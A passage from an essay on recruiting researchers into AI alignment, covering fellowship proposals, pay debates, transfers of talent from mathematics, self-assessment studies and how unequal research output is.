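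Fellows would start with a two-week retreat and could bring their families. They would spend the first week reading and the second talking to alignment researchers. Those who became interested could take a longer sabbatical and work mostly from home. The funder could also pay their employers, for example by giving Tao $10 million and UCLA $5 million.

Colbourn spent most of the document answering objections. One was that such people don't care about money. He replied that they could use it to fund scholarships or institutes in their own subjects. He also pointed out that Huawei had hired four Fields medallists, but acknowledged that they were still working on topics close to their earlier research, so their example is weak evidence that money can persuade someone to change fields.

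Colbourn thought newcomers could learn enough quickly, perhaps from a week of core readings, because alignment was pre-paradigmatic. A field without agreed methods has less to learn, but newcomers also lack an agreed standard for judging their progress. He wanted existing researchers to give advice and act as sounding boards, and thought it would be silly for them to supervise people smarter than themselves as if they were juniors. Even this would take some of mentors' already scarce time. He thought the time would be well spent unless the existing researchers could see a way to a full solution themselves.

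He worried most that fellows might come to enjoy the money and move on to making AI more powerful. He conceded that this could defeat the proposal, and suggested asking for a rough research plan before committing to anyone. He also expected some clever but irrelevant work that everyone would feel obliged to take seriously, but thought the urgency justified putting up with it.

Colbourn was about to publish the proposal in November 2022 when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major donor to AI safety, collapsed. Proposing to spend so much money then seemed inappropriate. By the time he published it in March 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he thought it was too late for the fellowship to be the best option. His first priority was now a global moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence. Research helps only if there is time to use the results,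 and a moratorium would provide some. He still hoped someone would run the fellowship, but nobody he had approached privately had been willing to.

### What a higher salary can buy

If an employer can't find enough good staff, the obvious remedy is to pay more. *Have You Tried Hiring People?* (2022) collects a debate about this from the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One commenter had read that effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, had $46 billion to spend. Another proposed that MIRI pay a search firm perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 for each person the firm found, instead of relying on a job page that several commenters found off-putting.

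Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting, replied that this works when the buyer can easily measure what it wants. A company that needs a faster program can pay engineers to speed it up and then time the result. Judging a report on alignment takes much longer, because someone has to check its claims and consider the arguments for why it matters.

Suppose an organisation hires 20 people and each writes one report a month. If a senior researcher needs a day and a half to judge each report, judging them all takes 30 working days, which is more than one person has in a month. Doubling the new hires' salaries would not make their reports quicker to judge. A second senior researcher could share the work, but the organisation can't find one.

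Daniel Kirmani, another commenter, suggested carefully reviewing a random sample of the reports and paying people according to the results. Checking one report in five would cut the reading to six days. The possibility of being checked might keep everyone working hard, but the best report would have an 80% chance of going unread. Spot checks therefore work better for an employer who wants steady quality than for one looking for a rare breakthrough. They also don't help when reviewers disagree about what good work is.

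Kokotajlo had another reason to doubt that money would motivate people. If a six-figure salary were enough, he asked, why had nobody who thought AI risk was science fiction produced a useful proof and asked for a job? Two commenters replied that they hadn't known anyone was offering such salaries, so the absence of such applicants is weak evidence that money doesn't motivate people.

The work trial that Schons and colleagues ran fits Kokotajlo's main point, since the best firms did excellent work on a task that someone else had defined. So higher pay should attract more engineers whose work an organisation can check, but it is less likely to help find someone to decide what they should build.

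Kirmani thought measurement might not matter much, because Bell Labs and the Manhattan Project had succeeded by gathering talented people and setting them to work. But the people at both could see for themselves whether a device worked, so they didn't need a panel to judge it.

### Who came, and why

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had spent most of his career on quantum computing, did move into alignment. In *OpenAI!*, he recounts that readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on it. He replied that, more than money, he would need a technical question that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. He said he had a terrible record at working on things just because he felt he should.

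Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and asked Aaronson whether he was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson announced in June 2022 that he was taking a year's leave to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. Money may have played some part, since according to one of the replies to P., Aaronson had provisionally offered to spend a year on alignment for $500,000, a tenth of Colbourn's basic offer.

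Aaronson ended up staying two years instead of one. His best-known result from that time is a watermark for text written by language models. A model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, such as 60% for "large" and 40% for "big", and then picking one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine the pick, but "large" still comes up 60% of the time across many passages. The text therefore reads just as well, and anyone with the key can check whether the words match the picks it would produce.

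In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson says that OpenAI never used the watermarking scheme, partly because it feared losing customers. Google DeepMind uses a very similar one in its Gemini models. Students can defeat the watermark by asking for an essay in French and translating it back. Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment have told him that they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not catch students who cheat. Watermarking helps people detect misuse, so it fits technical AI safety better than alignment.

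Aaronson now has a three-year grant to build a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. One of its problems is Christiano's conjecture that if a neural network avoids a certain bad output on all of an astronomical number of possible inputs, this is never a coincidence. Under the conjecture, some short, quickly checkable proof would show with high confidence that the network is not just a random one. Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have not settled it, but they have worked out which kinds of random network the question makes sense for.

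Aaronson also said in the talk that, after a few years, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists like him could do for alignment. He had a collection of separate problems where theory had helped or plausibly might. That counts as useful research, but it falls short of the "highly promising directions" toward a full solution that Colbourn hoped to buy.

In July 2026, four years after Aaronson joined OpenAI, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal and announced after the ceremony that he was joining too. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to study AI. He thinks the best place to work on AI safety is inside a machine-learning lab, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026). In September he announced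 that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, where he is scientific director. The institute will bypass academic peer review to publish ideas as quickly as possible, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, joined the institute's scientific advisory panel, although he says he is no expert and is less worried than Tsimerman. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that Tsimerman made the move because he feared that AI could kill everyone and saw little future in the kind of mathematical research he liked doing.

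The second reason did not exist when Colbourn was writing. He was trying to offer people something better than mathematics, which AI has since made less attractive to some of them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that they included a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward for as long as he had known her. Mathematicians give up less by changing fields once AI has solved their main problem, but they can still lose some respect for doing so. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports that Tsimerman's decision drew harsh criticism.

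In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the existential risk from AI. Tao published a guest post about the letter on his blog, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), and added a note supporting it. He was not eligible to sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry. He had also just joined 24 other Fields medallists in a declaration about AI companies' conduct in mathematics, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Supporting the letter and joining the declaration did not involve taking up alignment research. Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten belong to a group that advises OpenAI on mathematics, not alignment.

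### The argument about "legible geniuses"

About two weeks before Aaronson's announcement, Yudkowsky argued that recruiting such people would not work. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that you can't just pay $5 million each to "a bunch of legible geniuses from other fields" and expect great alignment work. By "legible" he meant that outsiders can easily see their ability. He gave several reasons, some better than others.

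*They made their names in fields with quick feedback, and may do less well without it.* Mathematicians can often go without quick feedback. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before announcing a proof. But he knew throughout what would count as success, which people working on alignment often don't. In the talk *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) said that scientists generally need either data or a clear mathematical theory as an outside check on whether they are wrong, and that alignment had had neither until very recently. His own work fits Yudkowsky's premise fairly well. He made progress on the watermark and on Christiano's conjecture, where he could tell whether he was right, and much less on the general question of what theory can contribute.

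*They chose a field where their ability would be easy to see, even if humanity needed them elsewhere.* Many of them chose mathematics when they were very young and almost nobody worked on alignment. The premise applies better to people who heard the arguments and still stayed away. Aaronson had known the arguments since around 2005 and admits he waited until advances such as GPT-3 made the subject easier to defend to critics. But he and Tsimerman both eventually started working on alignment, so choosing such a field at 18 doesn't rule someone out at 40.

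A funder deciding whether to recruit leading mathematicians needs to know whether the necessary ability is less rare among them than among other people. Yudkowsky's premise that hardly anyone has the ability doesn't address that. If the premise is true, leading mathematicians probably lack the ability, but so do the members of any other group the funder could recruit from.

*They don't know where the real difficulties are and can't tell good work from bad, and neither can the funders.* Yudkowsky added that he would have to evaluate everything himself, and that he did not have the stamina. This is Kokotajlo's problem of measurement again, and it is the hardest of Yudkowsky's reasons to answer. Aaronson's talk gives the example of famous theorems in complexity theory about how a weak but honest checker can get true answers from a powerful, untrustworthy machine. OpenAI's alignment team hoped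 that these theorems might help people supervise advanced AI. But they apply only to statements already in mathematical form, and Aaronson suspects that putting "this AI will do what I want" into that form is most of the problem.

One partial solution is for experts to pose the problems. Christiano needed to explain only once why his conjecture matters. People who know nothing about alignment can then check any proof of it, whereas an expert has to judge every open-ended report. Other experts, such as Christiano, can also do some of the judging that Yudkowsky thought he would have to do himself.

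Even if all four premises were true, they would only be reasons not to expect *great* work. A mathematician who never finds the core difficulty could still do well on a question an expert has chosen, and that would meet Shah's bar.

Colbourn replied that his dream team would let existing experts choose the fellows, so a funder would not have to rely on prizes. But experts can name only people they know of, and they disagree about what the field needs. Wentworth, for example, would probably choose more physicists than Karnofsky would. Colbourn also argued that, with so much at stake, somebody should at least try the idea. How much a trial could reveal depends on how closely ability in alignment follows ability in other fields.

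### How often the best at one thing are the best at another

Colbourn accepted that people at the very top of one field are rarely at the top of another. His example was Michael Jordan, who was the world's best basketball player but never became a top baseball player. A simple model gives an idea of how strong this effect could be.

Let X be a person's mathematical ability and Y their ability in alignment, both measured in standard deviations from the population average. Suppose X and Y follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each follows a bell curve and a single number, the correlation ρ, describes the link between them. The heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of about 0.5.

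The one-in-a-million level on a bell curve is 4.753 standard deviations above the average. Worldwide, about 8,000 people are above it in mathematics. For someone exactly at that level, alignment ability has its own bell curve:

mean = ρ × 4.753

standard deviation = √(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.5, the mean is 2.377 and the standard deviation is 0.866. To be one in a million at alignment too, the person must exceed this mean by

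(4.753 − 2.377) ÷ 0.866 ≈ 2.74 standard deviations

The chance of that is about 0.3%. With ρ = 0.8, the mean rises to 3.803 and the standard deviation falls to 0.6, so the person needs to exceed the mean by only 1.58 standard deviations. The chance is then 5.7%.

Mathematicians above the cut have a slightly better chance of being among the 8,000 best at alignment than those exactly at it. Averaged over the 8,000 best mathematicians, the chance is about 0.45% if ρ is 0.5, or about 36 people, and about 10% if ρ is 0.8, or about 800 people.

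The same method works for lower bars. The table is for someone exactly at the one-in-a-million level in mathematics.

| Level in alignment | Chance if ρ = 0.5 | Chance if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 52% | 99% |
| One in a thousand | 20% | 88% |
| One in a million | 0.3% | 5.7% |

These results give some support to both Yudkowsky and Colbourn. With ρ = 0.5, a top mathematician has only a 0.3% chance of being one of the best people in the world for alignment. But that is 3,000 times the chance for someone picked at random, so a funder with no better information should start with the mathematicians. More than half of them would also be in the top 1% at alignment, which may be enough for work that an expert has already defined.

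If ρ is 0.5, a funder would have to pay about 330 such people to expect one who is also one in a million at alignment. At $5 million each, that would cost $1.65 billion, more than seven times what donors gave the field in 2025. If ρ is 0.8, about 18 people would be enough, and they would cost roughly $88 million.

On these figures, a small trial might also reveal little. Suppose a funder pays ten people and none turns out to be one in a million at alignment. The chance of that result is 97% if ρ is 0.5 and 56% if ρ is 0.8, so it would be weak evidence about which value is right. A lower bar would make the trial far more informative, as long as someone could judge the work correctly. About two of the ten should reach the one-in-a-thousand level if ρ is 0.5, and about nine if it is 0.8.

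The correlations are invented, since nobody has measured ability in alignment across a population. The bell-curve model also implies that very few people are extreme in two ways. Colbourn thought there was some evidence that a few people are exceptionally good at almost everything. If so, the overlap would be larger than the model predicts.

Selecting people by prizes instead of mathematical ability lowers the chance that they are also exceptional at alignment. A Fields Medal also depends on luck and on finishing the work before the age limit of 40. Suppose that success in winning prizes has a correlation of 0.8 with mathematical ability, which has a correlation of 0.5 with ability in alignment. If prizes have no other connection to alignment, their correlation with it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Someone at the one-in-a-million level for prizes then has only about a 0.09% chance of being at that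 level for alignment.

The model also applies to any two of the groups that Colbourn considered inviting. If five abilities, such as mathematics, programming and chess, each had a correlation of 0.5 with the others, the world's 8,000 best people at any one of them would include only about 36 of the 8,000 best at any other. The five groups would therefore contain nearly 40,000 different people. A funder who wants "the world's best" would have five almost entirely separate groups to choose from, even before asking any panel for its dream team.

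Finding a better proxy could help far more than raising the pay. In the model, raising the proxy's correlation with alignment ability from 0.5 to 0.8 makes each invitation about 19 times as likely to reach someone who is one in a million at alignment. Colbourn's two-week retreat might provide such a proxy if it ended with a small research project, because two weeks of alignment work are probably a better indicator of alignment ability than a medal in another field.

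## Whether able people know that they qualify

The funder would have chosen Colbourn's fellows, so they would not have had to decide whether they were good enough. In most other recruiting, candidates first decide for themselves whether to apply. MATS could assess 2,203 people in summer 2026 only because each of them had thought it worth applying. Surveys and calls for volunteers depend on the same judgment. A count based on applicants will be too low if able people wrongly rule themselves out, and one based on the survey question "Could you do this work?" will be too high if many people overrate themselves. The CV search by Schons and colleagues avoids most of this problem because nobody had to volunteer, although modest engineers may understate their abilities on their CVs.

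### People who doubted themselves

*Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (Salamon, 2009) invited people to join projects at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became MIRI. Salamon wrote that more than one brilliant, capable person had not contacted the institute because they weren't sure they were "good enough". She urged such people to write anyway: "Let us be the one to say 'no'." She argued that glancing at an extra application takes little time, while missing a capable applicant would be a much greater loss.

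Several people who replied had felt the same doubt. A software developer from Sweden had worried about being nowhere near talented enough for the previous summer's programme, but went and later returned. The developer's main regret was waiting so long to get in touch. Another reader had become an intern despite similar doubts and was now back as a volunteer, writing academic papers. A third had spent a fair amount of time on an email to Salamon because of the diffidence she described.

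These stories come from people who overcame their doubts and were glad they had. People who rightly doubted themselves had less reason to post. The fellows' projects included publicising a website and improving a wiki, so doing well on them didn't show that someone could do alignment research. The internship offer that surprised the commenter mic is slightly better evidence because it came from a research group, but it is only one person's experience.

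Some of the doubt came from "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", which Yudkowsky wrote around 2002. A seed AI is one designed to improve itself. Readers who replied to Salamon remembered Yudkowsky warning that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and that everyone else could donate money or compete for a few places for programmers who weren't geniuses. The text made one reader think of Reid Barton, who won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though the reader suspected that Yudkowsky's minimum was considerably lower. Another had given up on being useful to the institute, and applied only after other people were more encouraging.

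Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing the small team that would write the final system, not everyone who might work for the institute, and that the text needed updating. In the notation N(b, c), readers had applied the bar b for one extremely demanding job to all the others.

One reader complained that the text "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'", but understood that Yudkowsky had written it because he kept meeting people who thought they could easily solve the problem. A severe warning may not deter those people, since someone who is sure of being the exception will apply anyway, but it may deter a careful person who takes it seriously.

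### Other reasons to stay away

People can also be confident in their ability and still not apply. In the debate about salaries, one commenter compared MIRI's advertisement for research fellows to instructions for joining a cult. *Have You Tried Hiring People?* also includes a reply from Froolow, a commenter in Britain who went through the steps MIRI recommended. Applicants first had to attend a workshop, but in ten minutes of searching Froolow found only past workshops, the latest from 2018. Applicants were also supposed to attend several meetings of a local group and post original ideas on MIRI's forum, apparently unpaid. Froolow thought the advertisement looked like a scam, and noted that the nearest group to Terence Tao's office was six hours away by car.

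That reaction isn't evidence of whether the reader could do the work. People with good offers elsewhere may even be the most likely to leave, since they have the least reason to put up with a strange application process.

Other able people lack qualifications that an employer can assess. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Hepburn called some of them "capable, but unassessably so". Someone may have learned a great deal about alignment from years of reading LessWrong, but can hardly list that as a qualification. The usual way to get such qualifications is through a first degree, a master's in machine learning and then a doctorate, which together take most of a decade. Hepburn said that some people never apply because the advertisement asks for a doctorate.

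In the same collection, Toon, who had worked on the now-defunct project RAISE, said "this myth that you need to be super smart" was off-putting. Toon was in a perfect position to try alignment research but did not want to waste six months getting nowhere. Toon thought it might be possible to do the work without being smarter than other people, but added that either half of that could easily be wrong.

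Toon may not have misjudged anything. A person who puts their chance of success at 30% can be right and still sensibly keep their current job. If 1,000 people like that stay away, about 300 of them could have done the work, even though none of them misjudged their own ability.

### How well people judge themselves

Psychologists have studied self-judgment in many other kinds of work. In the best-known research, *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), Cornell University students took tests and estimated how well they had done. In one study, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the American law-school entrance test, then estimated their scores and their percentile ranks, where 50 is exactly average and 99 is the very top.

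| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual percentile rank | 12 | 86 |
| Their own estimate | 62 | 68 |
| Actual score out of 20 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Their own estimate | 14.2 | 14.0 |

The study's best students placed themselves 18 percentile points too low, and guessed a slightly lower score for themselves than the worst students did. For a count of able people, this matters more than the study's famous finding that the worst students thought they were above average.

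Kruger and Dunning thought that weak students can't tell a good answer from a bad one, while strong students wrongly assume that the others found the test just as easy. To check this, they ran a similar study with a grammar test, then invited the bottom and top quarters back a few weeks later to mark five classmates' tests each. The strong students' marks correlated better with the true scores, averaging 0.66 against 0.37 for the weak students. After marking, the strong students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the weak students, who had seen the same range of answers, did not lower theirs.

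Critics have argued that statistics can explain much of the original pattern. The 45 students placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average. If every student had guessed 61 regardless of how they had done, the bottom quarter would have been 49 points too high and the top quarter 25 points too low. The real errors were 50 and 18. The estimates are close to what we would expect from people who know little about their rank and tend to rate themselves somewhat above average.

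Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this criticism. They accepted that the lowest scorers were almost bound to overestimate themselves, but argued that chance alone would make the top scorers' errors about as large. The tendency to think oneself better than average explains the difference, because it increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. Scientific American also notes that students' guesses about their scores were not terrible. The weakest students guessed about 20 percentage points too high and the strongest about 15 too low.

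The marking experiment is harder to dismiss, since it found a difference in how well students judged other people's work. But under either explanation, people near the top of a group tend to underestimate how far ahead they are, so a recruiter doesn't need to know which one is right. People considering alignment are especially likely to underestimate themselves in this way, because they mostly see published papers by the field's best researchers and hardly ever see other people's applications.

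People have some insight into their own abilities, but not much. The most useful figure for estimating how many people could contribute is the correlation between how people rate themselves and how they perform. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29. Another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32.

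Zell and Krizan also compared different kinds of task and self-rating.

| Correlation is higher for | | Correlation is lower for | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language skills | 0.63 | Nonverbal skills, such as spotting a liar | 0.09 |
| Simple tasks | 0.32 | Highly complex tasks | 0.20 |
| Familiar tasks | 0.32 | Unfamiliar tasks | 0.26 |
| Tasks with an objective score | 0.30 | Tasks that another person judges | 0.22 |
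| Ratings of a specific skill | 0.28 | Ratings of general ability | 0.18 |

The differences are mostly small, and some rest on only two meta-analyses, but for someone outside the field, alignment research belongs on the right-hand side of almost every row. Zell and Krizan suggest that the largest difference comes from feedback. Language learners constantly find out whether others understand them, but people rarely learn whether someone they took for a liar was telling the truth. In alignment research, an engineer whose code crashes gets more feedback than a theorist preparing for systems that don't exist yet.

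### A thousand suitable people

An invented example shows how errors like these could affect a count. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 people are suitable for alignment work, that self-ratings correlate at 0.5 with suitability, and that only people who rate themselves in the top 1% apply. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for mathematicians, 129 of the suitable people apply, about one in eight. The other 871 applicants are unsuitable.

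If researchers asked all 100,000 people whether they were in the top 1%, then 1,000 would say yes. That total is right, but 87% of those who said yes would not be in the top 1%. The total is right only because people in this example use the correct cut-off. If they thought only one person in a thousand could do the work, 100 would say yes.

Recruiters can raise or lower this cut-off by changing how they describe the job. Yudkowsky's text probably raised it, while Salamon was trying to lower it. The table shows the effect for two values of the correlation.

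| Who applies | Applicants | Suitable applicants, correlation 0.5 | Suitable applicants, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% by self-rating | 100 | 23 | 8 |
| Top 1% | 1,000 | 129 | 56 |
| Top 10% | 10,000 | 523 | 307 |

The last column is closer to what psychologists have measured. With a correlation of 0.3 and the 1% cut-off, if an organiser found all 56 suitable applicants and assumed that everyone suitable had applied, they would underestimate the number of suitable people by a factor of about 18.

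We can also use the table to check Salamon's claim that an extra application takes little time to handle. With a correlation of 0.5, moving the cut-off from 1% to 10% brings in 9,000 more applicants, of whom 394 are suitable. That is 23 extra applications for each extra suitable person, or just under four hours' reading at ten minutes each. This would be time very well spent if a reader could recognise the right person in ten minutes, but the evidence from MATS suggests that this is often impossible. Salamon faced the problem on a much smaller scale, having received only 19 emails when she counted them.

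More applications also burden the applicants. *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a first application form often takes only 30 to 120 minutes, and that people can easily spend as long deciding whether to fill it in. Since offers are hard to predict, the post recommends applying to find out. This is good advice for one person who has the time. If everyone in the top 10% followed it, about 19 in 20 applicants would be unsuitable, and many of them would learn only that they had failed. One anonymous interviewee in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* had found trying to enter the field demoralising and had received little feedback.

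A recruiter could measure the effect of wording by sending a stern notice to a random half of a large mailing list and an encouraging one to the other half, then giving every applicant the same work test. If more people passed from the half that got the encouraging notice, the stern one must have been keeping able people away. If that half produced only more people who failed, the stern notice would be saving time for both the recruiter and the unsuitable applicants.

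### When nobody has a settled standard

The example assumes that each person either is or isn't suitable. In a pre-paradigmatic field, neither the candidate nor the person judging them has an agreed standard of suitability.

Kruger and Dunning faced a mild version of this problem in another of their studies, which tested how well 65 students could recognise a funny joke. To get correct answers, they asked eight professional comedians to rate 30 jokes, then excluded one whose ratings did not agree with the others'. This was reasonable, because comedians regularly find out whether audiences laugh. Alignment researchers get no comparable feedback, so a judge who disagrees with all the others might be the only one who is right. Wentworth, who thinks that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, would presumably be excluded from many panels under the same rule.

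Unreliable judges also make candidates look worse at judging themselves than they are. Suppose candidates' self-ratings and an expert's ratings each correlate at 0.5 with the candidates' true ability, and their errors are unrelated. The two sets of ratings then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Someone who treats the expert's ratings as the truth will conclude that candidates know very little about their own ability, although they judge it as accurately as the expert does. Zell and Krizan give a similar warning about their own results for tasks that another person judges.

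Standards can also change. MIRI once required new researchers' research taste, or sense of which questions were worth pursuing, to match its own extremely closely. It later relaxed this requirement somewhat because it thought it understood the subject better. A mathematician could therefore have become suitable within a few years without learning anything new. If she had correctly ruled herself out under the old requirement, she would have had little reason to check again.

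One anonymous interviewee in the collection went further and suggested that senior people in a pre-paradigmatic field may have no more insight than anyone else. If so, a rejection gives little information about the person rejected. That claim seems too strong for work like the unlearning experiment, where two graders could check whether the code was correct, but it is more plausible when someone proposes a new direction.

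Asking for advice does not fully solve the problem. A commenter on the interviews described a newcomer who asks an experienced researcher what to do and then does it, losing whatever new approach she might have found. If the researcher instead tells her to think for herself, she tries to be original in the way she already knows how, and most people's ideas turn out to be "surprisingly unsurprising". Either way, she still doesn't know whether she could have found something new.

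### Trying the work

People who can try the work for a short time don't have to decide in advance whether they qualify. Remmelt, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work in teams on research projects, said that concrete research helps participants see where they could make progress. They learn less by wondering whether they would be a good fit. A trial of a few days or weeks would also remove much of Toon's objection to losing six months.

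Doing a task may not be enough to show people how good they are at it, however. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings made after a task were hardly more accurate than those made before it (their correlations with performance were 0.29 and 0.27). Kruger and Dunning's best students became more accurate only after marking other people's tests. A trial might therefore teach participants more if they read several other people's attempts at the same problem before judging their own.

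A poor result can also mislead. Hepburn warned against reading too much into how someone does at AI Safety Camp, because people often join projects that were someone else's idea or were bound to fail, and they may be the only good person on the team. The organisers were planning to let mentors propose the projects, which should help, but the camp would then be a weaker test of whether participants could choose a good problem themselves.

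For a worldwide count, the main weakness of trials is that people have to sign up for them. Someone who thinks alignment needs the next Einstein won't apply for a two-week trial either. A researcher could instead choose people at random and pay them to take part. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people in the example took a perfectly accurate test, about ten would pass. Ten passes would be compatible with a true total of about 500 to 1,800, which is still much better than estimating 56 from the applicants. But everyone invited would have to accept. If half refused because they felt sure they would fail, the researcher would again be counting only people who thought they might pass.

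Even then, the trial would measure only what people can do now. The physics student who has never trained a model belongs in the capable pool, but she might do badly in a two-week trial and wrongly conclude that she doesn't qualify.

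## Why contributions do not add up like heads

Suppose a perfect test found 10,000 people capable of useful alignment work. A funder still couldn't tell from that number how much progress they would make. A few of them might do most of the valuable work. Many might try the same idea, or wait for the same few people to tell them what to do. AI systems might also take over the tasks in the test before some of the 10,000 had finished training.

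### How unequal research output is

In the salary debate in *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that research might be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for much of the total. He imagined that the best people were 100 times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, who were 10 times as productive as those at the 90th, with two more tenfold drops by the 80th. By the 70th percentile, people were worse than useless. He added "Or something like that", so this was not a serious estimate. But if it were even roughly right, a headcount would be almost worthless, because someone at the 95th percentile would produce 1,000 times as much as someone at the 80th.

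Studies of published science have found much smaller gaps. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 scientists with one paper, about 25 had two and one had ten. Under this rule, a scientist at the 95th percentile has 12 papers and one at the 80th has three, a ratio of four rather than 1,000.

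In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, reported that publication rates in large laboratories roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. He suggested that this happens because publishing takes several abilities whose effects multiply. He listed eight, including choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

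For a lognormal distribution, the inequality depends on one number, the spread s, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. The top 1% of people produce this share of the total:

share = Φ(s − 2.33)

Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. The top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average.

| Spread s | Share of output from the top 1% | Share from the bottom half | Output at the 99th percentile, compared with the median |
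|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 16% | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 20% | 7% | 33 times |
| 2 | 37% | 2% | 105 times |

A hundredfold gap between an exceptional researcher and a typical one is therefore possible if s is about 2. But even then, someone at the 95th percentile produces only five times as much as someone at the 80th. For that ratio to reach Kokotajlo's factor of 1,000, s would have to be 8.6, and the top 1% would then produce almost all the output.

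However, Kokotajlo was talking about usefulness, and papers are a poor proxy for it. He also thought that research questions differ enormously in importance, so one good paper on a very important question could be worth more than ten great ones on a moderately important one. Suppose output has a spread of 1.5, the importance of people's questions has a spread of 2, and the two are unrelated. The combined spread is then √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and the top 1% of people produce 57% of the value. Many of them would be in that group because they chose a more important question, not because they worked faster.

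Equally able people can produce very unequal results. Suppose 100 equally able researchers each have a 1% chance of a result worth 100 points. If one of them succeeds, that person produces all the value, but each of the 100 had the same expected contribution of one point, so nobody could have identified the winner in advance and saved money by hiring only that person.

A heavy tail can be a reason to recruit more people if nobody can tell in advance who is best. The best of 1,000 people will typically produce about 4.6 times as much as the best of 100 if the spread is 2, but only about 2.1 times as much if the spread is 1. This assumes that the extra 900 are as able on average as the first 100, and that someone recognises the best work.

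Neither Lotka's rule nor the lognormal curve allows for negative contributions. Lotka counted only scientists who had published something, and lognormal output is always positive. Someone's contribution can be negative only if they affect other people's work, for example by taking up more of those people's time than the result is worth.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

In 2023 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers would cut the time it needs to about a quarter. Soares had noticed that each new person with the vision to lead research went off in a new direction. Wentworth's arrival, for example, had not really sped up Yudkowsky or Christiano. Assistants and practical support might make one such leader twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways to get more than one leader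 to pursue the same direction, and had failed.

He thought this was a healthy way for a field to begin, but it worried him because time might be short. In a deliberately crude model, he supposed that every leader's approach would work but would take 30 years. In that case, finding ten more leaders would not produce a solution any sooner.

One reader replied that the result depends on assuming that each approach takes exactly 30 years. If the time instead follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years, n leaders working separately can expect the first success after 30/n years, just as if they had shared the work perfectly. The table adds a case in between, where each approach is equally likely to take any time from 20 to 40 years, and the expected wait is 20 + 20/(n + 1) years.

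| Leaders | Always 30 years | Between 20 and 40 years | Exponential, average 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 30 | 22 | 3.3 |

The exponential case is very optimistic, because it assumes that an approach is as likely to succeed in its first month as in any later one. If every approach needs at least 20 years of work, recruiting more people cannot bring success any sooner than that. Other readers expected most approaches to fail completely, in which case extra leaders mainly raise the chance that anyone succeeds. If each leader's approach has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten leaders and 92% with fifty.

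Another reader thought it strange to expect any large project to speed up in proportion to its staff. Programmers have a saying, Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Someone has to teach the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other grows from 45 in a team of ten to 190 in a team of twenty. The same reader thought a good mathematician should expect to fail many times at managing researchers, and should leave the job to someone skilled at it. The person who eventually connects Yudkowsky's ideas with Christiano's might be someone different from both. If so, Soares's experience may partly reflect a shortage of the people MATS calls Amplifiers and Connectors.

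The field's habits may also keep contributions from adding up. One reader pointed out that academics usually have to build on earlier work to get published, while people who write about alignment online can get more attention by inventing their own version of an idea. Another thought that even failed research helps later researchers, because a newcomer can read about a dead end instead of working on it for a year.

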